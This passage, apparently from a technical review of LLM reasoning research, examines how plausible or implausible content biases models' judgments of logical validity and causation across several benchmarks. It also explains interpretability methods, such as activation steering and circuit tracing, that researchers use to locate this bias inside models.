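Content made hardly any difference to the scores. GPT-4o got 55.58% on familiar questions, 55.76% on meaningless ones and 55.67% on contradictory ones. GPT-4o-mini got 59.13% on contradictory questions and about 56.4% on the other two sets. GPT-3.5 scored between 48% and 51% on all three. Gui and Ji infer that the models were not relying on strong spurious correlations here, possibly because CLadder is too complex and formal for surface cues to help.

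Scores this close to 50% are weak evidence of that. If a model can solve a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 55.6% means it solves about 11% of them. Even if contradictory content made the model guess on every question, its accuracy would fall by less than six points. This is a floor effect, similar to the ceiling effect in the easy comparisons about puddles and seas.

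A strong bias can also produce a score of 50%, as in the fire-alarm example. In CLadder, the numbers in the question determine the answer, which may differ from what people expect from the story. A model that ignored the numbers and always gave the expected answer would score 50% if the numbers matched expectations in half of the questions.

GPT-4o's results with written reasoning support Gui and Ji's interpretation better. Its three scores rose to between 70% and 72.4%, so they stayed close together even though they had room to fall. CLadder also tells the model to imagine a world with no causes beyond those listed, which may discourage answers from general knowledge, whereas PrOntoQA only asks whether a statement is true or false.

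### Obligations and permissions

The benchmark in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) makes the same three-way comparison for reasoning about what people must and may do. It uses templates for two tasks. In one, a model judges an inference from a single premise, such as from "you must do this" to "you may do this". In the other, it judges a syllogism. For example, if all first-year students must submit assignments and Mia does not have to, it follows that Mia is not a first-year student.

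The researchers filled each template with familiar, contradictory and meaningless content. "It is not obligatory to eat breakfast" is familiar, while "It is not obligatory to care for your children" is contradictory. One of the meaningless sentences is "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet", although "flibbertigibbet" is an old word for a silly, talkative person. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model which was not tested, generated the content, and the researchers corrected it where necessary.

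There were 640 single-premise problems and 480 syllogisms about obligation and permission. The scores below are percentages for models that answered without worked examples or written reasoning.

| Model | Single premise: familiar | Meaningless | Contradictory | Syllogism: familiar | Meaningless | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 81.4 | 79.1 | 75.0 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
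| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 87.3 | 72.3 | 83.1 | 73.1 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0 | 60.0 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 41.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Phi-4 | 75.9 | 84.1 | 88.0 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 68.8 |

On the single-premise task, GPT-4o's scores resemble its scores on PrOntoQA. It scored 6.7 points lower with meaningless content than with familiar content, and another 15 points lower with contradictory content. But on syllogisms it did worst with meaningless content. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worst with meaningless content on both tasks, as GPT-3.5 did on PrOntoQA. Familiar content usually gave the best results, but the order of the other two varied.

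Phi-4's scores on familiar and contradictory single-premise problems are probably in the wrong columns. As printed, they make Phi-4 look like an exception that did best on contradictory problems and worst on familiar ones. The other models' percentages fit 200 familiar problems, 220 meaningless ones and 220 contradictory ones, but Phi-4's 88.0% on contradictory problems does not correspond to a whole number out of 220. If the two scores are swapped, all three of Phi-4's scores correspond to whole numbers of problems and together give exactly the overall score that Ozeki and colleagues report, 82.5%. Phi-4 would then have done best on familiar content and worst on contradictory content, as GPT-4o did.

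The totals imply that the familiar set has 20 fewer invalid arguments than each of the others, which could by itself skew the comparison. Models did very poorly on some of the invalid patterns. For example, they often accepted the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie", which the benchmark counts as invalid even though standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, allows it. If the missing arguments were of this kind, leaving them out would raise the familiar scores by several points.

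Wording also caused errors unrelated to plausibility. GPT-4o answered that "You can choose to take care of your health" does not follow from "You must take care of your health". In the benchmark, "can choose to" expresses permission, but the model interpreted it as meaning that the action was optional, which is a reasonable reading.

### Other explanations for the gaps

A difference in accuracy between two sets of questions shows a content effect only if the sets do not differ in some other way that affects accuracy. Random strings may introduce such a difference, because an unfamiliar string such as "lnqgv" may break into several tokens that have no meaning together. Tang and colleagues tested this by giving ChatGPT different labels for the same family relations. It scored between 52.4% and 55.5% with random strings, depending on the prompt, and between 52.3% and 57.2% with labels like "r1".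 It did no better with meaningless labels that each formed a single token than with the longer strings. Splitting into tokens therefore explains little of the loss in accuracy, although all these scores are so close to chance that the test could have missed a larger effect.

ChatGPT also made up meanings for the strings, and when it did, it was no longer solving a problem without content. It took "ntoea" to mean "not outgoing" and "atis" to mean "artist". In one answer, it rejected a statement containing the label "icers" on the grounds that the person was not an ice skater.

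Long lists of facts may be harder to search when all the labels look alike. Tang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to work out a rule from examples of a relation. With meaningless labels, it found the right rule in 7.1% of cases when it saw all the facts, and in 67.9% when the researchers first removed the irrelevant ones. But removing irrelevant facts made little difference when ChatGPT only had to apply a rule, so the difficulty of searching does not explain its low scores on deduction.

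Notation also affected the size of the gap. Tang and colleagues presented familiar problems in English and meaningless ones in logical notation, because ChatGPT did best on each in that form. On one family tree, it scored 69.3% on the familiar problems and 52.6% on the meaningless ones, a gap of 16.7 points. Familiar names raised accuracy by 20.3 points when both versions were in English and by 8.8 points when both were in notation.

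Saparov and He's comparison has a different weakness, because all their true questions came from three ontologies. Each prompt had eight worked examples, which the program generated independently. If it chose each ontology equally often, the chance that none of the eight examples used the same ontology as the test question was (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. In the other 96% of prompts, the model could have seen some of the relevant categories and steps in an example. Repetition within the prompt, as well as pre-training, may therefore partly explain why the model did better with true ontologies.

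This cannot explain the scores that Gui and Ji obtained without worked examples. But if their familiar questions also cover only a few topics, they are less independent than 400 separate problems, and the true margin of error is wider. The sample questions in their paper deal with numbers, cats and butterflies.

Models may also have memorized some test questions. Saparov and He put their data and code online in 2022, so later models may have been trained on them. Gui and Ji compare accuracy on familiar and contradictory questions to detect leaked test data or spurious correlations, but a drop in accuracy does not show which is responsible. A model that had memorized the original questions would score higher on familiar content. It could also score lower on contradictory content, if it recognized an altered question and gave the answer to the original. Random strings would make such recognition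 less likely.

Memorization of test questions cannot fully explain content effects, because Lampinen and colleagues found them in syllogisms they had newly written. The tokenization of odd strings also cannot explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse on contradictory questions than on meaningless ones, because the contradictory questions used ordinary words. If odd strings made the meaningless questions artificially hard, the true effect of contradiction on accuracy would be larger than the difference in scores.

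A model might also wrongly treat a PrOntoQA question such as "True or false: Wren is furry" as a question about the real world, in which case it would be reasonable to disregard a strange premise. However, a model that always did this would fail nearly every question whose real-world answer was the opposite of the correct one. GPT-4o got 67% of the contradictory questions right, so it must have followed the stated rules much of the time, unless many of those questions had no clear real-world answer.

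## Judging cause and effect from familiar event pairs

Causes and effects usually occur together, but two events can also occur together because something else causes both. Smoke sets off fire alarms and makes people cough, but switching off the alarm would not stop the coughing. Events that are normally cause and effect may also be unrelated in a particular case. If the alarm rang during a test at noon and everyone left at five to go home, the alarm did not make them leave. A model that judges causation by how often texts mention two events together cannot distinguish these cases from ones where one event caused the other, and it cannot identify which event is the cause.

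*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) discusses the well-known correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats per person and how many Nobel laureates it has per person. National wealth, which probably increases both, explains the correlation better than chocolate does.

Some causal questions, such as what usually causes accidents, call for world knowledge. But someone who asks what caused an accident according to a particular report wants an answer from that report, even if it describes an unusual chain of events.

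### Topic similarity instead of causation

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test from 2011, requires general knowledge. Each item describes an event, and the test taker chooses which of two options is its more likely cause or effect. For example, the effect of "The accident was my fault" is more likely to be "I felt guilty" than "I pressed charges".

Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, found that a model that only rated how similar two sentences were in meaning answered 66.8% of COPA questions correctly. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, got 69.5% after fine-tuning on COPA. To see whether fine-tuned models also relied on similarity, Han and Wang added the event in the question as a third option. This option is wrong because an event cannot cause itself, but it is also the option most similar to the event. BERT's accuracy fell to 11.6%, compared with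 59.3% when the third option was a random sentence. DeBERTa, the best of the four models they fine-tuned, fell from 90.8% to 77.9%.

Han and Wang also gave the models a random question type, so that about half of the items asked for a cause instead of an effect or the reverse. BERT still scored 69.0%. They expected that a model that relied on the question would guess on the altered half, which would have lowered BERT's score to about 60%. But neither option answers an altered question, and even a careful person who had to choose might pick the more closely related one.

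The new test, BCOPA-CE, is more convincing because its two options are a real cause and a real effect of the same event. For an accident, the cause is "I was absent-minded" and the effect is "I felt guilty". Both are on topic, so the model has to use the question to choose between them.

| Model | COPA (%) | BCOPA-CE (%) | COPA, with added penalty (%) | BCOPA-CE, with added penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
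| BERT | 69.5 | 51.5 | 71.1 | 64.1 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 73.0 | 87.7 | 83.9 |
| ALBERT | 88.0 | 80.5 | 89.4 | 86.7 |
| DeBERTa | 91.6 | 72.3 | 92.2 | 86.3 |

BERT was close to chance on BCOPA-CE, and DeBERTa lost 19 points. The last two columns give the results after Han and Wang changed the quantity that fine-tuning minimises to

L = (1 − λ) × L_answer + λ × (z₀ − z₁)²

Here L_answer is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and z₀ and z₁ are the scores the model gives the two options when the question is reversed. Neither option should score higher in that case, so the second term penalises any difference between the scores. Even with λ at 0.01, this recovered much of the lost accuracy. An earlier remedy, which balanced how often each word appeared in right and wrong options, made all four models worse on BCOPA-CE.

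### Stories with unusual causes

COPA cannot show whether a model would follow a text that disagrees with common knowledge. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, using stories whose causal structure they had fixed in advance. They had a language model propose events, linked some of these into chains in which each event causes the next, and had the model write about 2,500 stories that followed the chains. Researchers who had not seen the chains read 100 of the stories and recovered the correct order for 98% of them.

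Yamin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B whether one event in a story caused another. Indirect causes counted, so each event in a chain was a cause of every later one. The main results are for GPT-4o.

In one experiment, some stories mentioned causes before effects, and others mentioned effects first. One backward story says that a charity fundraiser was possible because a wine tasting had attracted generous patrons, and that the wine tasting resulted from an art exhibition. Although the wording makes the causes clear, GPT-4o did much worse on backward stories than on forward ones, and its accuracy tended to fall further as the chains of events grew longer. It often assumed that the event mentioned first was the cause.

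The next experiment used only forward stories, so the order of events could not cause errors. This time, some of the links contradicted common knowledge. In one story, a stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, so within the story the job makes her happier. GPT-4o did well when a story agreed with common knowledge and poorly when it did not.

Yamin and colleagues repeated the test with chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other websites. They asked the model itself which links were unusual, and it identified about 5% of the links, such as streambank erosion causing higher prices. A language model wrote the "semi-synthetic" stories, and the "real-world" stories joined sentences from the original web pages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

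| Stories | Direct answer | With written reasoning | From the extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Semi-synthetic, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Real-world, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Real-world, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Written reasoning recovered only about 6 points of the loss on conflicting pairs. The model improved much more when it wrote out the whole chain of events and the researchers read the answer directly off that chain, without asking the model again. This also removed the disadvantage of backward stories. But the improvement disappeared when the model was given both its own chain and the backward story and asked to answer. The researchers suspect that building the chain makes the model work through the entire story, and that seeing the story again lets it return to the shortcut.

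The change of task may explain part of the improvement. The model was asked for a chain, so it only had to put the events in order and could not answer that stressful jobs do not make people happy. Extracting the graph did not noticeably help in CauseNet stories where an event had several causes or effects, but the model had also lost less accuracy on those stories.

Some of the errors on real-world stories may also be defensible. One story joins a sentence about fatigue causing accidents in mines and factories with one about accidents as the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. The second sentence is plainly about different accidents. Such links count as one continuous chain in the answer key, but a careful reader might not see them that way. This is less of a problem for the semi-synthetic stories, where the model still got only two thirds of the conflicting pairs right.

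### Questions about recent news

Another way to keep a model from relying on memory is to test it on text written after its training. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalProbe-2024, a benchmark based on BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024. GPT-3.5 turned the articles into questions about causes and effects, each with some background from its article. For the hard version, GPT-3.5 also made up false cause-effect pairs as wrong options.

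Chi and colleagues distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. At level 1, a model retrieves causal knowledge from its parameters or from the text in front of it. At level 2, it works out causal knowledge that may be new. They argue that current models only reach level 1, and support this with the following scores, in percent:

| Test | Source | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
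|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Text from before 2011 | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | Text from before 2020 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | Text by ChatGPT | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | News from 2024 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | News from 2024 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

All four models did worst on the news questions. Three of the four did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, which contradicts Chi and colleagues' claim that accuracy falls steadily as the text becomes newer. The tests also differ in more than age. The hard version of CausalProbe uses the same articles as the easy one, yet every model scored 5 to 7 points lower on it, so the way GPT-3.5 wrote the questions clearly matters. Any mistakes GPT-3.5 made in the answer key would also lower the scores.

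The publication dates are good evidence that the models were not trained on these articles. Chi and colleagues also offer a less helpful statistical check. It looks at the words in a text to which a model assigns the lowest probability, on the theory that text from the training data contains fewer very unlikely words. The news questions scored as more predictable than COPA, which would normally suggest that they were more familiar to the models. Chi and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that they were less familiar.

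New articles can also describe familiar kinds of cause and effect. A flood in March 2024 closes roads for the same reasons as any earlier flood. And if the background passage states the cause, finding it there counts as level 1 under the researchers' definition. The scores therefore do not isolate the ability to derive new causal knowledge, although they do show that these questions were harder for the models.

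### Causal links that the evidence does not support

Models can also report a causal link that the evidence doesn't support. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used a standard task from psychology. Each problem lists 20 to 100 patients and states who received a treatment and who recovered. The recovery rate is the same with and without the treatment, for instance 40% in both groups. The model then rates the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective).

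Across 1,000 such problems, the average rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o-mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Any rating above 0 counts as an error, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some models may avoid the ends of a scale. This tendency could explain a rating of 10, but it is unlikely to explain a rating of 75.

Ratings were no lower for invented treatments, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", than for real ones, such as paracetamol for fever, so knowledge of particular drugs cannot account for the effect. But the words "medicine" and "disorder" are enough to suggest a very familiar pair of events, taking a medicine and then recovering. A test with two events that have no usual connection would show how much this familiarity affects the ratings.

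More recent models have a similar problem with suggestive stories. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave people and nine models two scenarios, one about a surge in emails before a decision on a promotion and one about business owners' visits before a change in prices. They asked them to rate how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". The average rating was 4.34 for people, 5.37 for the models, and 6.24 for GPT-5.2.

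The models did respond to evidence. GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.55 when the decision came before the emails and the price change before the visits, and rose to 6.98 when the text confirmed the connection. Its rating when the text only suggested a connection was much closer to the second figure than to the first. Asking the models to write out their reasoning lowered their average, but it stayed 11% above the human average.

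Whether 6.24 is a mistake is partly a matter of judgment, since the researchers chose scenarios in which a connection was plausible. Because there were only two scenarios, the 100 answers that Mai and colleagues collected per model give a precise estimate of how a model responds to those stories but little evidence of how it would respond to others.

Other models err in the opposite direction. In *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of events from news reports, half of them causally linked. Some pairs are hard to judge, such as one from a report of an earthquake that flattened seven villages and killed ten people. The flattening may have caused the deaths, or the earthquake may have caused both separately. In texts of 600 to 1,000 words, GPT-3.5 was 46.8 points more accurate on linked pairs than on unlinked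 ones, because it reported far too many links. In texts under 300 words, Qwen2.5-14B was 49.3 points less accurate on linked pairs, because it missed many links. A version of the same Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 reported too many links at every length, so later training can evidently reverse the bias.

To reduce these errors, Zhao and colleagues also asked whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one, if everything the earlier event didn't affect stayed the same. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-14B each answered this question and the ordinary one five times. The method reported a link only if the later event seemed more likely with the earlier one than without it. Across the three text lengths, the average gap between linked and unlinked pairs was 11.6 points, compared with 23.8 for GPT-3.5 alone and 28.3 for Qwen2.5-14B alone. Accuracy was 72.5%, compared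 with 68.3% and 69.3% for the two models alone. The researchers deliberately combined models with opposite biases, so some of the errors may simply have cancelled out.

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues offer a general explanation for why models get some causal questions right and others wrong. Their explanation starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals, the three kinds of question in CLadder. According to a theorem about this hierarchy, observations can determine the effect of an intervention only when combined with assumptions about what causes what.

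The chocolate example shows why. The correlation could come from either of these models:

- laureates = 2 × chocolate + noise
- chocolate = wealth + noise, and laureates = 2 × wealth + noise

Under both causal models, chocolate consumption and the number of Nobel laureates rise together. But if a government handed out free chocolate, the number of laureates would increase only under the first model, in which eating chocolate produces more laureates. More data on the correlation would not show which model is right.

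Zečević and colleagues point out that the text language models learn from contains causal facts, so the theorem does not necessarily rule out reliable answers about interventions, even though the models carry out no experiments. A physicist can infer from measurements that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can pick this up from a Wikipedia article. The model then only has to learn which answer goes with questions about altitude and temperature. The researchers call such patterns "correlations of causal facts".

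They formalise the idea with structural causal models, which are sets of equations like the ones above. The variables in what they call a meta model can be facts about other causal models, such as whether altitude influences temperature. They conjecture that when a language model succeeds at causal inference, its training text contained correlations between such facts. Text also contains false causal claims, which would explain why the answers are sometimes wrong. On this view, language models are "causal parrots" that repeat causal claims from their training text, and the researchers' own tests suggested that the models of the time did even this poorly.

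Willig, one of the paper's two lead authors, is more optimistic in a set of slides titled *Beyond Causal Parrots*. Text describes interventions as well as observations, as when someone explains what they changed and what happened next. Willig cites a 2023 study by Lampinen and others, which found that seeing experts' interventions, together with explanations, can be enough to learn strategies that generalise. The essay *Are LLMs on the Path to AGI?* makes the related objection that a system that learns only correlations can still learn when to produce text containing causal reasoning. It adds that such text is essentially no evidence either way about whether anything inside the model reasons causally.

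The theorem also matters little when the question supplies the causal information, as Yamin and colleagues' stories do. Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right causal answer, regardless of where it got the fact. The dispute is therefore mostly about questions that no stored fact can answer.

### Recalling causes and reasoning about them

Evidence that models recall causal facts does not show that they cannot reason causally without them. There is plenty of evidence for recall, partly because many tests reward it. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) surveyed 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that a significant proportion tested only for "causal parrots", models that repeat causal facts from their training data.

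A model that loses accuracy when familiar words are removed may depend on recalled knowledge and still be able to reason about causes. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the nouns in two causal tests with placeholders such as "X1". The average accuracy of nine large models fell from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE and from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, which asks what would have happened in different circumstances. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning once familiar words are gone. But both tests ask about everyday causes and effects, and a question without its nouns often lacks the information needed to answer it, so even a perfect reasoner would lose accuracy.

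CLadder is a fairer test, because the numbers in each question determine the answer. The same models lost only 6.7 points on its questions about interventions, and replacing words with labels such as X2 had garbled some of those questions. One gives figures for people who "drink coffee" but asks about "X2 coffee". Another gives figures for freckles under the label X3 but asks about X2, which stands for something else.

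Yamin and colleagues' results are evidence against the strong claim that models cannot reason without stored facts. When the model wrote out the chain of events in the semi-synthetic stories, it correctly judged 98.7% of the pairs that conflicted with its stored knowledge. But those stories stated every link explicitly, and following stated links is only a small part of causal reasoning.

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) tested whether models can build up causal knowledge of their own. The researchers generated artificial worlds in which yes-or-no variables affect one another according to fixed rules, such as "C happens if A happens and B does not". They fine-tuned language models on text descriptions of examples from each world, so that the models acquired the knowledge through training, as they do in reality, rather than from a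 prompt. They then tested the models on simple prediction, reasoning about associations and reasoning about interventions.

The models learned individual rules, which they could not have remembered from pre-training. They could also apply these rules when some situations became more or less common, if training had included a few examples of the new mix. But they struggled to combine rules into causal chains they had not seen, handle new kinds of scenario, and use what they had learned in one task for a related one. The study concludes that models store causal information piece by piece without forming an accurate picture of the whole world.

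Models also had trouble combining causal steps in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, which tested models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on a mathematical word problem. As the causal paths became more complex, every model made more errors except o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

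## How plausibility and validity are represented inside the model

Accuracy scores show that plausibility affects a model's judgments of validity, but not how. If a model's parameters are public, researchers can look for the cause by reading and changing any of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

### Directions in activation space

Researchers call these numbers activations. The hidden states that Lepori and colleagues studied are lists of activations, and each layer of a model produces one list for every token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studied a version of Llama 3.1 with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. Just as two numbers mark a point on a flat map, 4,096 numbers mark a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A vector describes a move through such a space and has a direction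 and a length. On the map, for example, a vector could be "add 3 to the first number and 1 to the second".

Researchers can find a direction for a concept by subtracting the average activations for one group of inputs from those for another, much as Lepori and colleagues did. The result is called a difference-in-means vector. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 4) when it answered "valid" and (2, 3) when it answered "invalid". Its validity vector would be (3, 1). If the averages were (3, 6) for statements it called true and (2, 3) for those it called false, its plausibility vector would be (1, 3).

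Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the top half of the fraction, 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. Both vectors have length √10, so the cosine is 6/10 = 0.6. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0.

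A direction that separates two groups of activations may still have no influence on the model's answer. Researchers test for an influence with activation steering, in which they add a vector in that direction to the activations while the model is running and let the later layers continue from there. If adding the validity vector turns "invalid" answers into "valid" ones, the change in activations caused the change in answers.

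### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues applied these methods to their 1,280 syllogisms. They combined the 64 possible pairs of premise forms with ten sets of words, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each combination. About 42% of the arguments are valid. They tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters.

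They measure the content effect (CE) from a model's accuracy, A, on four groups of syllogisms:

CE = ½ × [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

Each difference compares syllogisms whose plausibility suggests the right answer with ones whose plausibility suggests the wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it got 100% of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions right, but only 60.92% of those with implausible conclusions. For invalid arguments, it got 98.04% right when the conclusion was implausible and 67.50% when it was plausible. So:

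CE = ½ × [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½ × (0.3908 + 0.3054) = 0.348

The content effect would be 1 for a model that judged validity purely by plausibility and 0 for one that ignored plausibility. It would also be 0 for a model that called every argument valid, because that model would be right about every valid argument and wrong about every invalid one, plausible or not. The content effect therefore has to be read together with accuracy.

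| Model | CE, direct answer | CE, written reasoning | Accuracy, direct answer (%) | Accuracy, written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 77.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.096 | 81.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 80.6 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.014 | 86.5 | 96.7 |
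| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3 | 97.5 |

Written reasoning reduced the content effect in every model except Qwen3-32B, where the effect was already small. Differences of about 0.01 mean little, since the percentages for direct answers are consistent with test groups of only 75 to 120 syllogisms. The paper's appendix gives 0.017 instead of 0.014 for Qwen3-14B with written reasoning.

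When the models answered directly, plausibility affected their judgments of valid arguments more than invalid ones in nine of the ten models, and affected both about equally in Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 28.7% of those with an implausible one. On invalid arguments, its accuracy differed by 12 points between plausible and implausible conclusions. Plausibility also biased the students tested by Evans and colleagues, but it affected their judgments of invalid arguments more.

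### Overlap between validity and plausibility

In a separate task, Bertolazzi and colleagues had the models judge 1,056 of the conclusions as true or false in the real world, without any premises. They then used the activations at the last token before the answer to compute a validity vector from the syllogism task and a plausibility vector from the separate task. They grouped the activations by the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct, to capture what the model treated as valid or true.

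To check that the vectors affected the answers, the researchers added or subtracted each one to push the model away from its original answer. A vector's steering power is the share of answers that flipped. It was near 0 in the early layers and close to 1 in some late layers for both the validity and plausibility vectors. They compared the two vectors only in layers where steering power was above 0.75.

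In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine similarity between the plausibility and validity vectors was 0.53 to 0.64, although one passage of the paper gives the lower end as 0.48. Some similarity might arise because both tasks offer two answers and use the same words. As controls, the researchers made one vector from judging which of two terms was broader, using the same ten sets of words, and another from judging whether requests were harmful. The cosine similarities between these control vectors and the validity vector were between −0.17 and 0.13.

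Bertolazzi and colleagues then used each vector in the other task. In some late layers, adding the plausibility vector made the models accept as valid most of the arguments they had previously rejected, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. The validity vector likewise changed judgments of whether statements were true. In nine of the ten models, steering with the other task's vector flipped more than 75% of answers in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it flipped at most about 50%.

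The evidence from cross-steering partly overlaps with the evidence from the cosine. In the two-number example, adding the plausibility vector (1, 3) also moves the activations along the validity direction by 60% of that vector's length. If a model's answer depends on where its activations lie along that direction, some answers will flip. But the experiment does confirm that the model uses the part the two vectors share.

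The researchers also tested whether models with more overlap had larger content effects. They used three wordings of each prompt, with and without written reasoning, which gave 57 usable combinations of model and prompt. Their regression can be written as:

predicted CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (if the model answers directly)

By this formula, an increase in cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.64 goes with an increase of 0.06 in the content effect, about a third of the difference between direct answers and written reasoning. The association is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its size is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0.10 to 1.01. The 57 combinations come from ten models in three families, so other differences between the families could partly explain the association.

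Overlap between the vectors cannot be the whole explanation, because written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing their similarity. One possible reason is that the researchers took the activations just before the final answer, when the written steps may already have determined that answer.

### Removing the plausibility component

If overlap causes the bias, pushing activations away from plausibility should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations for all the validity questions and subtracted the average for all the plausibility questions. They multiplied the resulting vector by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single layer while the model judged syllogisms.

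In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy rose from 81.62% to 82.21%. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper reports that this model's accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, but it gives the same 96.70% for the model's accuracy with written reasoning, so the number may be a copying error. These results are for the best layer in each model, which the researchers chose by how well it reduced the content effect while preserving accuracy.

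The vector may not isolate validity from plausibility. Validity questions include two premises and ask for "valid" or "invalid", while plausibility questions give one statement and ask for "true" or "false". The difference between the averages also reflects these differences in format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a simple classifier that perfectly separated a model's activations for three types of reasoning, but only because the questions were formatted differently.

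### A circuit for syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced which parts of GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019, produce its answer. Steering a layer does not show this. They gave the model the premises "All A are B" and "All B are C", followed by "Therefore, all A are", and counted the answer as correct if the model gave "C" a higher probability than "B".

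The researchers used activation patching. They recorded the model's activations on the normal premises, then replaced the second "B" with a new letter, which broke the link between the premises. Next, they ran the model on the broken version and restored the original activations one component at a time. If restoring a component moved the prediction back towards "C", that component helped to connect the premises. They were most interested in attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another.

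The researchers found a circuit, a set of components that work together, with four stages:

1. Some early heads favour "B", because "B" followed "A are" in the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that "B" appears in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score of "B".
4. Later heads carry "C" to the end of the text, where it becomes the prediction.

Kim and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, and the model did as well as before on problems written with letters. Performance dropped when they did the same to the heads inside the circuit. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for these problems.

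With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was also largely sufficient when the premises were true, as in problems about men, humans and mortals, but not when they were false, as with "All people are blond". The researchers conclude that other heads, which encode knowledge of the world, contaminate the reasoning. But those heads must also have contributed something the model needed to solve the problems with false premises, because switching them off should have helped if they only favoured believable endings.

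Another experiment gives better evidence of contamination. The subject of the argument, such as "men", should not affect whether the model prefers "mortal" or "humans" as the ending. But with real words, changing the subject reduced the model's preference for the correct ending by an average of 0.66, measured as the difference between the two words' scores before conversion to probabilities. This nearly halves the odds of the correct word against the other. When letters replaced the words, the average reduction was 0.00. However, the effect varied widely between problems.

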